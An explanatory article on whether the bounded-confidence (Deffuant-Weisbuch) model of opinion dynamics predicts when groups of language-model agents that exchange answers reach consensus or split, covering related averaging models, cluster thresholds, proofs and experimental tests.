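# Does the bounded-confidence model predict when AI agents that exchange answers agree or stay split?

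## The two systems being compared

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how members of a group change one another's opinions. Most of its models represent each member, or agent, as a number and use a formula to update that number after contact with other agents. Since about 2023, engineers have also built groups in which the agents are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Either kind of group may end in agreement (consensus) or in separate camps that no longer influence each other (fragmentation).

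Bounded confidence is the assumption that an agent responds only to opinions that differ from its own by less than a fixed amount, the tolerance threshold (d). In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, agents meet in pairs, and whether they reach consensus or split into groups depends on the size of this threshold relative to the spread of starting opinions.

In both systems, agents hold positions on a scale, interact repeatedly and reach an end state. The systems differ in what happens inside an agent between rounds.

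### One round of answer exchange

Five AI agents, all copies of one language model, might each receive the same photograph of a jar of plastic disks and be asked to estimate the number of disks on a scale from 0 to 500. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the agents can give different answers, such as 150, 200, 200, 250 and 400. A program then adds the other four answers to each agent's prompt, next to the agent's own, and asks for a new estimate. The agent that answered 400 receives four answers of 250 or less, and it may repeat 400, drop to 250 or give any other number. The program can repeat this until all five answers match or it reaches a fixed limit on rounds.

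The numbers in this example are made up, but the task comes from a real experiment. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) showed 14 photographs of such a jar, holding between 38 and 589 disks, to groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In one condition, each model saw the other two estimates and revised its own once. In another, the three models exchanged short messages in a simulated chat room for up to ten rounds, and 167 of 168 groups settled on a single number. However, the researchers had told the models to try to reach consensus, so this result doesn't measure how often they would have converged without that instruction.

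Most of the literature calls this kind of procedure multi-agent debate, but answer exchange is a plainer name, since many of the agents have no side to defend. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs and found no settled definition; only some researchers require the agents to reach a common answer. The designs vary less. In 72.2% of them every agent can read every other agent's messages, and in 86.1% the messages are passed along unedited. An agent therefore usually reads its peers' arguments as well as their answers, whereas an agent in a classical model can learn only its peers' positions.

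*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes the procedure formally, treating each first answer as a random draw from the same model. In every later round, an "answer-update operator" takes all the answers from the previous round and produces the agent's next one. The exchange ends with a majority vote. The operator is whatever the language model does with its prompt. Nobody wrote it down as a formula, so an experimenter who wants to know its shape has to measure it.

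### Training lineage

The five copies in the example share an origin, as agents in such systems usually do. All agents ran on the same base model in 81.5% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed. Models can also be less closely related, either because they came from one base model through different further training or because one learned from text that another produced. The term "training lineage" covers all three relationships.

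Lineage matters because related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was higher for pairs from the same developer and for pairs with the same base architecture. It was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which is a vision model based on a related text-only model.

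Whether agents share a developer is only a rough guide to how similar their errors are, and a group drawn from three companies may be less varied than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models that judge other models' responses and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Overlapping training data could produce this pattern, as could training on a competitor's outputs, which outsiders can rarely check.

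For the bounded-confidence model, the agents' lineage matters first because it affects the starting spread, which is the width of the range of opinions before any exchange. A modeller can spread simulated agents over the whole scale, but copies of one AI model given identical prompts differ only through random sampling, and often hardly at all.

### Agents whose rule is written down

Classical models start with the update rule. According to *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2022), modellers usually take a mechanism from sociology, or one that seems reasonable, turn it into a formula and study what follows, often relying on common sense instead of empirical validation. They have had little alternative, because data on how people's opinions change are scarce.

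Opinions in these models may be discrete, such as yes or no, or continuous. The continuous scale normally runs from 0 to 1 or from -1 to 1, according to *Opinion dynamics*, a review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025). A gap of 0.5 is half of the first scale but a quarter of the second, so distances can be compared between studies only as fractions of the full width. As fractions of their scale, the five jar estimates are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, with a starting spread of 0.5, or 250 disks.

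Three classical models besides Deffuant-Weisbuch matter for the comparison. Below, xᵢ(t) stands for the opinion of agent i in round t.

The oldest is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it can see, usually including its own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that agent i gives to agent j. Weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If all five jar agents weight everyone equally, they all reach 240 after one round. Unequal weights slow agreement and change the final value, but the group still converges if every agent influences every other, directly or through others, and each keeps some weight on its own opinion.

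Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, states two assumptions behind this result that are especially relevant to language models. First, an average always lies within the range of the opinions that go into it, so the distance between the most extreme agents cannot grow. Second, the weights depend only on who is connected to whom, not on the content or wording of a message. The first assumption also holds for bounded-confidence models, because they change only which opinions enter the average.

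The Friedkin-Johnsen model adds anchoring, the weight an agent keeps on the opinion it started with:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − λ₀) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + λ₀ xᵢ(0)

Here λ₀ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the formula is DeGroot's again. With λ₀ at 0.5 and the same equal weights, the jar agents move to 195, 220, 220, 245 and 320 and stay there in all later rounds. The spread has halved, but the group will never agree, even though there is no threshold. The agent at 320 still responds to all the others, but the weight on its own first answer keeps it from moving closer to them.

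In the Hegselmann-Krause model, agents average everyone within the tolerance threshold at once, themselves included. With Nᵢ(t) for the set of agents whose opinions lie within d of agent i's in round t, and |Nᵢ(t)| for their number, the formula in *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) becomes:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 / |Nᵢ(t)|) Σ xⱼ(t), summed over the agents j in Nᵢ(t)

Suppose d is 125 disks, a quarter of the scale. The four lower agents are all within reach of one another and meet at 200. The fifth, at 400, has no other agent within reach and does not move, so the group splits permanently into two clusters. If d is 175, the agents at 250 and 400 are within reach of each other and link the fifth agent to the rest. After one round the answers are 200, 200, 200, 240 and 325, and after two they are all 233. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007) describes both the Hegselmann-Krause and Deffuant-Weisbuch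 models as repeated averaging under a threshold. In Hegselmann-Krause an agent averages over its whole neighbourhood at once, whereas in Deffuant-Weisbuch it averages with one partner at a time. Answer exchange usually resembles Hegselmann-Krause in this respect, since each prompt tends to contain the whole group's answers.

### Why the outcome matters

People who run groups of AI agents often treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. In *MADRA* (2025), agents debate whether the label should be "safe" or "unsafe". The debate stops as soon as they all agree, and unanimity counts as high confidence.

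*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement among the samples correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but weakly (rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59). On the science questions, at least 80% of the samples from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases. Each sample was generated without access to the others, so social pressure cannot explain the errors.

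Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a procedure that draws eight answers from one model, retrieves further evidence if they differ, and stops when they are unanimous. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers matched in the first round for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. The starting spread of opinion was zero on all 746 questions, so a confidence threshold could not affect the outcome.

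An operator could use a model of consensus to judge how surprising a consensus is, though no such model can show whether the consensus is correct. If the agents' first answers were so close that almost any updating rule would have led them to agree, their agreement adds little to what those answers already showed.

A system whose agents stay split still has to output an answer. The debate procedure in *ARLArena* (2026) uses an odd number of agents to avoid tied votes, and if no majority has formed by the last round, it picks one of the remaining answers at random. Among the 97 designs in the review by Motger and colleagues that specify how the final answer is produced, 46.4% take a majority vote, 20.6% have the agents deliberate until they agree and 4.1% compute an average. A designated judge makes the final decision in 39.1% of all 151 designs, whether or not the agents agree. Another 4.0%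 combine the two approaches, usually calling in a judge only after a tie or a failed attempt at consensus. The choice of method can change the answer. With four jar agents at 200 and one at 400, a vote returns 200 and an average returns 240, which no agent holds.

### Three tests of prediction

The claim that a threshold model predicts what AI agents do has to pass three tests if it means more than that both systems sometimes agree and sometimes split.

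The cutoff test concerns single agents: they must stop responding to peers beyond some distance. Dhayalkar shows how to check this without assuming any rule in advance. The experimenter places an agent at one position, shows it a peer at another, records the revised position, and repeats this over a grid of positions. The measure is the share of the gap that the agent closes:

realized weight = (new opinion − old opinion) / (peer's opinion − old opinion)

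An agent that moves from 400 to 350 after seeing a peer's answer of 200 has closed a quarter of the gap, so the weight it gives the peer is 0.25. Dhayalkar took such measurements on a scale from 0 to 1 in 73,080 controlled exchanges with eight models. Plotting the weights against the distance between the two answers gives an update curve. Bounded confidence requires that curve to be positive at short distances and zero beyond d. A gentle decline would mean that agents discount distant opinions. That is a different and weaker claim, because even a little influence at long range can eventually bring two camps together. The experimenter should also ask the agent again without showing it a peer's answer, because some of the movement may not be caused by the peer.

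The next test is whether the cutoff distance d and the starting spread together predict how many clusters the group ends in. The experimenter must measure d on separate agents before running the group, because someone who picks d after seeing the result can nearly always find a value that fits. The model must also predict a split in some of the runs. A forecaster who knew nothing about thresholds and always answered "consensus" would have been right about 167 of the 168 jar groups.

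A rule that passes the cutoff test can still fail at this stage, because small errors can build up over many rounds. Dhayalkar found that classical averaging predicted a single step reasonably well but got the group's final outcome wrong. Counting clusters can also mislead. The anchored agents in the Friedkin-Johnsen example end on four different numbers, which a careless count would record as fragmentation. One way to distinguish anchoring from fragmentation is to change the other agents' answers slightly. An anchored agent will shift in response, whereas an agent beyond its threshold will stay where it is.

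The rival test is whether the threshold model forecasts better than the alternatives. The DeGroot model predicts consensus in any connected group, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model usually predicts lasting disagreement, so each may be hard to beat where its prediction fits. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) provide a template for this comparison in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*. They ran discussions among 30 agents on three contested topics, scored the opinions from -1 to 1, fitted eight models to some of the runs and compared the models' errors on the rest. Two of the eight left out social influence, which makes them useful baselines because agents can converge without influencing one another.

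The held-out runs are essential because a model with more parameters nearly always fits its training data better, and a tolerance threshold adds a parameter. When Probine and colleagues gave every connection between two agents its own weight, the error on the fitted runs fell, but the forecasts for new runs improved little or not at all.

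## How the pairwise rule unites or splits a group

Besides the starting opinions, the Deffuant-Weisbuch model needs only two numbers: the tolerance threshold d and the step size μ, which is the fraction of the gap that each agent closes when two agents influence each other. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, introduced the model during a European research project on environmental policy in farming. One step goes like this:

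1. Draw two agents at random. Call their opinions x and x′.
2. Compare the gap between x and x′ with d. If the gap is d or more, leave both agents where they are.
3. If the gap is smaller than d, move each agent towards the other by μ times the gap:

x → x + μ(x′ − x)  and  x′ → x′ + μ(x − x′)

The simulation then draws another pair, and continues until no meeting changes anything. The step size, μ, lies between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 the two agents move to their midpoint, and at smaller values some of the gap remains. *A pairwise averaging procedure with application to consensus formation* (Häggström, 2011) gives the example of someone who thinks the universe is 13.5 billion years old meeting someone who thinks it is 13.0 billion. They shift to 13.4 and 13.1 billion, so μ is 0.2. Neither would shift after meeting someone who thinks it is 6,000 years old.

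Because the two agents' opinions move by equal amounts in opposite directions, their sum stays the same, and so does the mean opinion of the whole group. If the group reaches consensus, it must therefore be at the mean of its starting opinions. Meetings can't make the group's average more accurate.

The Hegselmann-Krause model, in which all agents average simultaneously, does not necessarily preserve the group's mean, as Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis (2008) note in *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity*. In the jar example with d at 175 disks, the five agents started with a mean of 240 and agreed on 233 under this model, whereas under the pairwise rule they could have agreed only on 240. So if a group's mean drifts steadily in one direction, experimenters can conclude without estimating d that its agents are not following the pairwise rule.

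The rule also guarantees that every run settles. When two agents with a gap of g interact, the sum of all squared opinions in the group falls by 2μ(1 − μ)g². The sum cannot fall below zero, so agents can interact across a wide gap only a limited number of times. In the end, any two agents either share an opinion or are too far apart to interact. Häggström calls a sum of this kind "energy". Lanchier and Li (2020) use a different argument in *Probability of consensus in the multivariate Deffuant model on finite connected graphs* to prove that runs settle in every finite network, where any two directly connected agents end up either sharing an opinion or too far apart to interact.

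### Four agents and the order of meetings

Suppose four agents start at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, with d = 0.45 and μ = 0.5. At first, each agent is close enough to interact only with the agents next to it on the scale.

If the outer pairs meet first (0.1 with 0.4, and 0.6 with 0.9), one pair moves to 0.25 and the other to 0.75. The gap of 0.5 is wider than the threshold, so the group stays split into two pairs.

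Suppose instead that the middle pair meets first and both agents move to 0.5. The agent at 0.1 then meets one of them, and the agent at 0.9 meets the other. The opinions are now 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. No gap exceeds 0.4, so every pair can interact. Averaging can't widen the range, so the group converges on 0.5.

The group can still split even if the middle pair meets first. After the agent at 0.1 meets one of that pair and both move to 0.3, the opinions are 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. If one of the agents at 0.3 then meets the agent at 0.5, they both move to 0.4, and the agent at 0.9 no longer has anyone within reach. The other three eventually agree on about 0.37.

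If every pair is equally likely to meet at each step, then across all possible orders of meetings the group reaches consensus in one case out of nine, splits into two pairs in two, and splits three against one in six. Only the order differs between these cases, since the agents, the threshold and the step size are the same in all nine.

Lorenz and Urbig (2007), in *About the Power to Enforce and Prevent Consensus by Manipulating Communication Rules*, worked out how much someone can affect the outcome by controlling the order of meetings. If the agents are ordered by opinion, a cut at any point divides them into a lower and an upper group. The largest threshold at which a split is still possible equals the largest difference between the two groups' mean opinions that any cut gives. In the four-agent example, this threshold is 0.53, which comes from separating either the lowest or the highest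 agent from the other three.

Lorenz and Urbig's printed proof shows only that a split can be arranged up to this value. It is also true that no split can last above it, provided that every pair keeps getting chances to meet. A meeting can raise the total of the k lowest opinions but never lower it, so the mean of those opinions and the mean of the rest cannot move apart. Two surviving clusters must be at least d apart, which is impossible when d is above 0.53.

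An organiser who wants consensus has even more power. Lorenz and Urbig describe a "phone chain" in which the agent with the lowest opinion talks to the next lowest, which talks to the one above it, and so on to the top. The chain then repeats. With μ at 0.5, this produces consensus whenever the threshold d is more than twice the widest gap between neighbouring opinions. A thousand agents spaced equally along the scale are about 0.001 apart, so a threshold of 0.02 is more than enough. At that threshold, the same agents would form roughly 25 clusters if they met at random.

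Such orders almost never arise by chance in a large group. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2002) note in a footnote to *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* that predictions about the number of clusters hold with a probability close to one when there are many agents, although it is often possible to construct a sequence of meetings that contradicts them.

Small groups are also often split from the start. If five agents draw their opinions at random from the whole scale and d is 0.3, then in 61% of draws two neighbouring opinions lie more than 0.3 apart, and no order of meetings can close that gap. With 20 agents, this happens in 1.5% of draws. The published thresholds describe large groups. For groups as small as those in the jar experiment, or even the 30 agents of Probine and colleagues, the model gives a probability of consensus at each value of d, and an experimenter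 has to run simulations from the actual starting opinions to find that probability.

### The first simulations

Deffuant, Weisbuch and their colleagues gave agents random starting opinions between 0 and 1 and let any agent meet any other. For each threshold d, they ran 250 simulations with 1,000 agents and a μ of 0.5. Weisbuch and colleagues report a single cluster at the average starting opinion when the threshold was above about 0.3. At lower thresholds there were several clusters. Their number was roughly the integer part of 1/(2d), which gives two clusters at a threshold of 0.2 and five at 0.1.

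The 1/(2d) rule comes from a packing argument. A cluster draws in agents from up to d on either side, so it takes up a stretch of the scale about 2d wide. Neighbouring clusters therefore sit at least 2d apart, and the outermost ones sit at least d from the ends of the scale. A scale of width 1 has room for at most 1/(2d) clusters.

The simulated opinions filled the whole scale, so a threshold of 0.3 was 30% of the starting spread. If a large group's first estimates of the number of disks were spread evenly between 150 and 400, a range of 250, that threshold would equal 75 disks. This assumes an even spread, and other starting distributions change the threshold.

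In some of their runs, Deffuant and colleagues found that a few percent of the agents stayed near 0 or 1. They called these groups "wings" and excluded them from the published cluster counts. This exclusion explains most of the disagreement between the thresholds in the later literature.

### Why a chain of intermediate opinions breaks

Agents can split into several clusters even though no gap in opinion separates those groups at the start. With 1,000 agents and a threshold of 0.2, an agent in the middle of the scale starts with about 400 others close enough to interact with. Weisbuch and colleagues point out that a chain of agents with closer opinions initially connects any two agents, however far apart they are.

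An equation for very small d shows how the chain breaks. Write ρ(x) for the density of agents at position x, so that a high value means many agents hold opinions near x. The density then changes as

∂ρ/∂t = −(d³/2) μ(1 − μ) ∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

The second derivative on the right measures curvature, which is negative at the top of a hump and positive at the bottom of a valley. The minus sign in front therefore makes humps grow and valleys empty. With a plus sign, the equation would describe a kind of diffusion, which flattens humps and fills valleys. The other factors in front affect only the speed.

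An agent on the slope of a hump has more potential partners uphill than downhill, so most of its meetings move it uphill. Each move raises the hump and empties the valley slightly, which strengthens the pull on the agents still in the valley. Eventually the last of them join one hump or the other. If the two humps are more than d apart by then, no agents are left to connect them.

Agents that start out perfectly evenly spread still pile up a short way in from each end, because an agent at 0 can only meet agents above it and so moves inwards. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner (2003), in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, found that this disturbance travels from the ends towards the centre and breaks the distribution into patches. According to Lorenz and Urbig, averaging pulls the whole population together, while the piles near the ends pull agents out of the middle. The group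 splits if the middle empties before the piles get close enough to interact.

Ben-Naim and colleagues used an equation that also works when d is large. For a μ of 0.5 it can be written as

∂P(x)/∂t = ∫ [P(x − y/2) P(x + y/2) − P(x) P(x + y)] dy, with y running from −d to d

where P(x) is again the density of agents at x. The first product counts pairs whose midpoint is x, because both of their members arrive there when they meet. The second counts agents at x that meet someone within reach and leave. Since the equation tracks densities, it describes an unlimited number of agents and leaves out the luck of particular meetings.

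It also explains the spacing of the clusters. *Analysis of mean-field approximation for Deffuant opinion dynamics on networks* (Dubovskaya, Fennell and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the threshold is small, a standard technique can predict the number and location of clusters by adding faint ripples to an even distribution and calculating which ones grow. In the equation above, ripples fade if their crests are less than about 1.5 thresholds apart, and the fastest-growing ripple has crests about 2.25 thresholds apart. Ben-Naim and colleagues solved the full equation numerically and found a spacing of 2.155 thresholds between large clusters. The 1/(2d) rule assumes a spacing of 2 thresholds, so it slightly overestimates the number of clusters when d is small.

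### Why the literature gives 0.27, 0.3 and 1/2

Ben-Naim and colleagues fixed the threshold at 1, let opinions range from −Δ to Δ, and varied Δ. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) gives the equivalent threshold on a scale from 0 to 1 as d = 1/(2Δ). The table lists the changes they found, in order of decreasing d.

| Value of d (scale 0 to 1) | Change as d falls below it |
|---|---|
| 0.500 | A tiny cluster appears near each end of the scale |
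| 0.267 | The large central cluster splits into two |
| 0.222 | A new cluster, tiny at first, appears between the two large ones |
| 0.152 | A tiny cluster appears on either side of the central one |
| 0.123 | The central cluster, by now large, splits into two |

The main body of the group splits in two when the threshold d falls below about 0.27. Just below that value, the two halves settle near 0.3 and 0.7, about one and a half thresholds apart. The 1/(2d) rule puts the split at 0.25, where the formula equals 2. In simulations with 1,000 agents the change is gradual, because random differences in starting opinions and meetings lead some runs to one main cluster and others to two at the same d. By 0.3, the runs reliably end in one main cluster. The figures 0.25, 0.27 and 0.3 are all estimates of the threshold for the same split.

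The value 1/2 is the threshold for a different event, complete consensus. Fortunato (2004), in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus*, counted a run as consensus only if every agent ended in the same cluster. With 10,000 agents who could all meet one another, almost no runs reached consensus at thresholds below 0.46. The share rose steeply between 0.46 and 0.5, and above 0.5 every run reached it. Just below 1/2, runs without consensus often ended with one huge cluster and a few agents outside it, sometimes only one.

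The dividing value of d is 1/2 because, once most agents have gathered at 0.5, an agent at 0 or 1 is half the scale away from them. If d is larger, every agent is within reach of the central cluster and eventually joins it. If d is smaller, an agent at either end can join only if it first moves inwards by meeting agents that are still on their way to the centre. A few agents don't meet any in time, so they stay outside the cluster.

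Ben-Naim and colleagues estimate how many agents are left behind. When Δ is slightly more than 1, say 1 + ε, a strip of width ε at each end lies out of reach of the exact centre. Agents leave the strip at a steady rate by meeting others, so the number remaining after time t is proportional to ε·e^(−t). Meanwhile, the main group's width shrinks in proportion to e^(−t/2), and the meetings stop when that width is about as small as ε. By then e^(−t) is about ε², so the number of agents left in the strip is proportional to ε³. Close to the threshold of 1/2, halving the distance from it therefore cuts the number left behind to about an eighth.

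In the rate equation, each outlying cluster holds less than half a percent of the agents when the threshold is between 0.267 and 0.5, or fewer than five in a group of 1,000. Tiny clusters also form between large ones when d is small. The large clusters are 2.155 thresholds apart, so a tiny cluster halfway between them is 1.08 thresholds from each, slightly too far to interact with either.

At a threshold of 0.4, the same run can count as consensus for Deffuant and colleagues and as disagreement for Fortunato. The relevant threshold for a group of AI agents depends on how its operator defines agreement. If the procedure stops only when all the agents agree, as in *MADRA*, the relevant threshold is 1/2. For a majority vote, it is 0.27, because a few dissenting agents don't change the result. Both values assume many agents and an even starting distribution.

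### Which results have proofs

The value 0.267 comes from solving an equation on a computer, and nobody has derived it exactly. Mathematicians have proved that the equation describes large groups in which anyone can meet anyone. Gómez-Serrano, Graham and Le Boudec (2010) show in *The Bounded Confidence Model Of Opinion Dynamics* that as the number of agents grows, each agent behaves as if it were meeting partners drawn at random from the current distribution of opinions. They also prove that this distribution ends as a set of opinions too far apart to interact. According to *Scaling limits for continuous opinion dynamics systems* (2010), the probability that a group departs noticeably from the equation's solution falls exponentially with group size.

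Complete agreement at thresholds above 1/2 follows from Lorenz and Urbig's formula in the same setting. When a very large group is spread evenly from 0 to 1, any cut divides it into two parts whose means differ by 1/2. A cut at 0.2, for example, leaves a lower part with a mean of 0.1 and an upper part with a mean of 0.6. The largest threshold at which a split is possible is therefore 1/2. Lorenz and Urbig did not prove that random meetings in a large group almost never produce complete agreement below 1/2, but Fortunato's simulations and the estimate of stragglers both support this.

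The most complete result concerns agents on an infinite line, where each agent can meet only its left and right neighbours. Lanchier (2012), in *The critical value of the Deffuant model equals one half*, proved that with evenly distributed starting opinions the group reaches consensus if d is above 1/2 and fails to if d is below it, whatever the value of μ. The proof relies on agents for whom the average starting opinion, taken over any distance to the left or right, is very close to 0.5. These agents stay near 0.5 forever. When d is above 1/2, they can always influence their neighbours, so opinions near 0.5 spread outwards from them. When d is below 1/2, some agents near 0 or 1 have neighbours on both sides that stay close to 0.5, and these outliers never interact with anyone.

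Häggström gave a second proof and strengthened the result for d above 1/2, showing that each agent's opinion converges to 0.5. The case d = 1/2 was still open when Häggström and Hirscher (2013) published *Further results on consensus formation in the Deffuant model*.

The critical value is 1/2 for both a line and a mixed group, but crossing it has a larger effect on a line. One permanent outlier cuts a line in two, because the agents on its left can reach those on its right only through it. Below 1/2 the line therefore breaks into infinitely many finite stretches. In a mixed group, the same outlier would be just one dissenter beside a very large majority.

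Much less is settled for other networks. Fortunato's simulations suggest that the critical threshold is also 1/2 on square grids and two kinds of random network. The title of his paper calls this value universal, but he says his argument for this is not rigorous. On infinite grids with two or more dimensions, Häggström and Hirscher ruled out lasting disagreement only for thresholds above 3/4, and they did not prove that low thresholds prevent consensus.

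Finite groups have no sharp cutoff between agreement and a split. Häggström and Hirscher point out that even with the threshold d just below 1, all the agents might happen to start close to 0 or close to 1, with the two groups too far apart to influence each other. For two agents with random starting opinions, the probability of agreement is 2d − d², which rises smoothly through 51% at d = 0.3 and 75% at d = 0.5.

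Lanchier and Li found a guarantee that holds for every finite connected network, regardless of its size or shape. For opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, Li (2021), in *Mixed Deffuant Dynamics*, writes it as

probability of consensus ≥ (4d − 3)/(4d − 2)

The formula gives a useful lower bound on the probability of consensus only when d exceeds 3/4. At d = 0.9, the bound is 37.5%. It is also very loose, since at d = 1 it is only 50%, although all agents can then interact and consensus is certain. An experimenter with five or ten agents would learn far more from simulating them.

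### What the step size changes

μ corresponds to what Dhayalkar measures as the realized weight that an agent gives to a peer within the threshold. Its most obvious effect is on how quickly agents converge. Each meeting between two agents within the threshold multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2μ, so they agree after one meeting if μ is 0.5, but still have 90% of their disagreement left if μ is 0.05.

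The step size, μ, has little influence on the number of clusters in large groups. Ben-Naim and colleagues repeated their calculation with partial compromise instead of full averaging and obtained an almost identical pattern of splits. When Fortunato gave each agent its own μ, the threshold for complete agreement still appeared to be 1/2. However, *Statistical physics of social dynamics* cites two studies in which the final clusters did depend on μ when it was small. The step size also affects which cluster an agent joins. Deffuant and colleagues found that when μ was 0.5, agents who started about midway between two future clusters could end up in either. When μ was 0.05, most of them joined the nearer one.

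In small groups μ can decide the outcome. With d at 0.45 and μ at 0.5, the four agents at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 reached consensus in only one case out of nine. With the same d, their chance of consensus rises towards certainty as μ shrinks towards zero. Each meeting then moves an agent only slightly, so each agent responds to the average pull of all the partners within reach. The two middle agents are pulled from both sides and hardly move, while the outer agents approach them steadily. The distance from 0.1 to 0.6 starts at 0.5, just beyond the threshold, and soon falls below 0.45. From then on each outer agent can interact with both middle agents, and the group converges.

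Small steps and a favourable order of meetings can also reinforce each other. Lorenz and Urbig simulated "balancing" agents, which look for a partner with a lower opinion after meeting someone with a higher one, and for a higher one after meeting someone lower. These agents need to remember only their last meeting. In 3,000 runs for each setting, balancing made large clusters more common than random meetings did, and the benefit was greater with small steps (μ = 0.2) than with larger ones (μ = 0.5). "Curious" agents, which keep looking in the direction of their last partner, benefited less from small steps and in some runs split because of them. Both strategies made the groups take longer to settle.

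## What moves the threshold

The figures of 0.27 for one main cluster and 1/2 for complete agreement apply to a large group whose members start with opinions spread evenly over the whole scale, share one fixed threshold and meet in random pairs. Groups of AI agents seldom fit that description. They are small, their first answers tend to be close together, random sampling adds noise to their replies, and each agent usually reads all the others at once. Some of these differences can reverse the classical result, though others barely change it.

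### The threshold relative to the starting spread

Suppose a group's opinions start between a and a + w, so that w is the starting spread. Give every opinion x a new value y = (x − a)/w, which runs from 0 to 1. The gap between two agents on the new scale is |x − x′|/w, so the condition |x − x′| < d becomes

|y − y′| < d/w

The step x → x + μ(x′ − x) becomes y → y + μ(y′ − y), because a cancels and w divides both sides. The agents therefore still follow the Deffuant-Weisbuch rule on the new scale, with threshold d/w. Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, points out that the Hegselmann-Krause model has the same property. Two groups with the same d/w, the same pattern of starting opinions and the same order of meetings end in the same clusters, scaled to each group's range of opinions.

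If agents with d = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 give first answers that span 0.2, the ratio of d to the spread is 0.5 and the model predicts one cluster. If their answers span 0.8, the ratio is 0.125 and the 1/(2d) rule, with the ratio in place of d, gives four clusters. The rate equation of Ben-Naim and colleagues gives three large clusters just above a ratio of 0.123 and four just below it, so a real group could show either number. The same agents can therefore agree on one question and split on another. An experimenter who has measured d must also measure the starting spread for each question to predict the outcome.

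The ratio can mislead because w depends only on the two most extreme agents. If 99 agents are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 and one is at 1, the starting spread is 0.6, and with d = 0.1 the rule predicts three clusters. But the 99 behave like a group with a ratio of 0.5 and gather near the middle, while the last agent stays at 1 because no other agent ever comes within d of it.

### Uneven starting opinions and empty gaps

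For agents on an infinite line, Häggström and Hirscher found the exact critical value for almost any starting distribution. Let the starting opinions run from a to b with mean m. If no agent starts close to m, let h be the width of the empty gap around it; otherwise h is 0. The critical threshold is

d_c = max{m − a, b − m, h}

Above this value every agent's opinion converges to m, and below it the line breaks up. The formula gives these results on a scale from 0 to 1:

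| Starting opinions | Mean | Gap around the mean | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | none | 0.5 |
| Even from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | none | 0.1 |
| Half between 0 and 0.2, half between 0.8 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% between 0 and 0.2, 10% between 0.8 and 1 | 0.18 | none | 0.82 |

The second row shows the rescaling result again, since a spread one fifth as large requires a threshold one fifth as large. In the last row, a small minority makes complete agreement harder than an even division does, because the mean lies with the majority, 0.82 away from the most distant agents. That row also has an empty gap of 0.6, but the gap lies entirely on one side of the mean. Such a gap never needs a separate term, because it cannot be wider than the distance from the mean to the farthest agent on that side.

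As in the small groups of the previous section, a gap in opinions wider than the threshold rules out consensus, no matter which agents can meet. Agents average only with others on their own side of the gap, so they never leave that side. Häggström and Hirscher note that Shang, working independently on the same problem, published a conflicting formula because he overlooked this effect.

Gaps matter even more in groups where anyone can meet anyone, since these normally need a threshold of only about 0.27 to form one main cluster. Suppose half the agents start between 0 and 0.3 and the other half between 0.7 and 1, with d = 0.35. The ratio d/w is 0.35, which would normally be more than enough. But the gap of 0.4 is wider than d, so the group stays in two equal camps at about 0.15 and 0.85. Raising d to 0.45 makes agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the members of each camp converge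 before anyone influences the other camp, the camps settle 0.7 apart, too far to influence each other.

The formula covers only bounded scales. Häggström and Hirscher show that if starting opinions have no upper or lower limit, no fixed threshold produces consensus on an infinite line, because some agents always start too far from the rest. The spread in any finite group is finite, but it can be very wide when a question allows a number of any size, such as a count of disks with no stated maximum.

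The result also extends to agents that hold positions on several questions and compare them by straight-line distance. Hirscher (2014) proved in *The Deffuant model on Z with higher-dimensional opinion spaces* that, when some agents start near the mean, the critical value is the distance from the mean to the farthest starting opinion. For two independent questions, each with answers spread evenly from 0 to 1, this is the distance from the centre of a square to its corner, about 0.71. Agents who must be close on both questions need a larger threshold to agree than agents who discuss only one.

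### Agents with different thresholds

When two agents have different thresholds, one can influence the other without being influenced in return. An agent with a threshold of 0.4 moves towards a partner 0.3 away, but the partner, whose threshold is 0.2, does not move.

Weisbuch and colleagues simulated 200 agents, 192 with a threshold of 0.2 and eight with a threshold of 0.4. Two large clusters, near 0.35 and 0.75, lasted for a long time, as expected from the lower threshold. The eight agents with the higher threshold stayed around 0.5, where they could respond to both clusters, and their occasional contact with the others slowly drew the clusters together. Once the clusters were less than 0.2 apart they merged, and by 12,000 meetings the whole group agreed.

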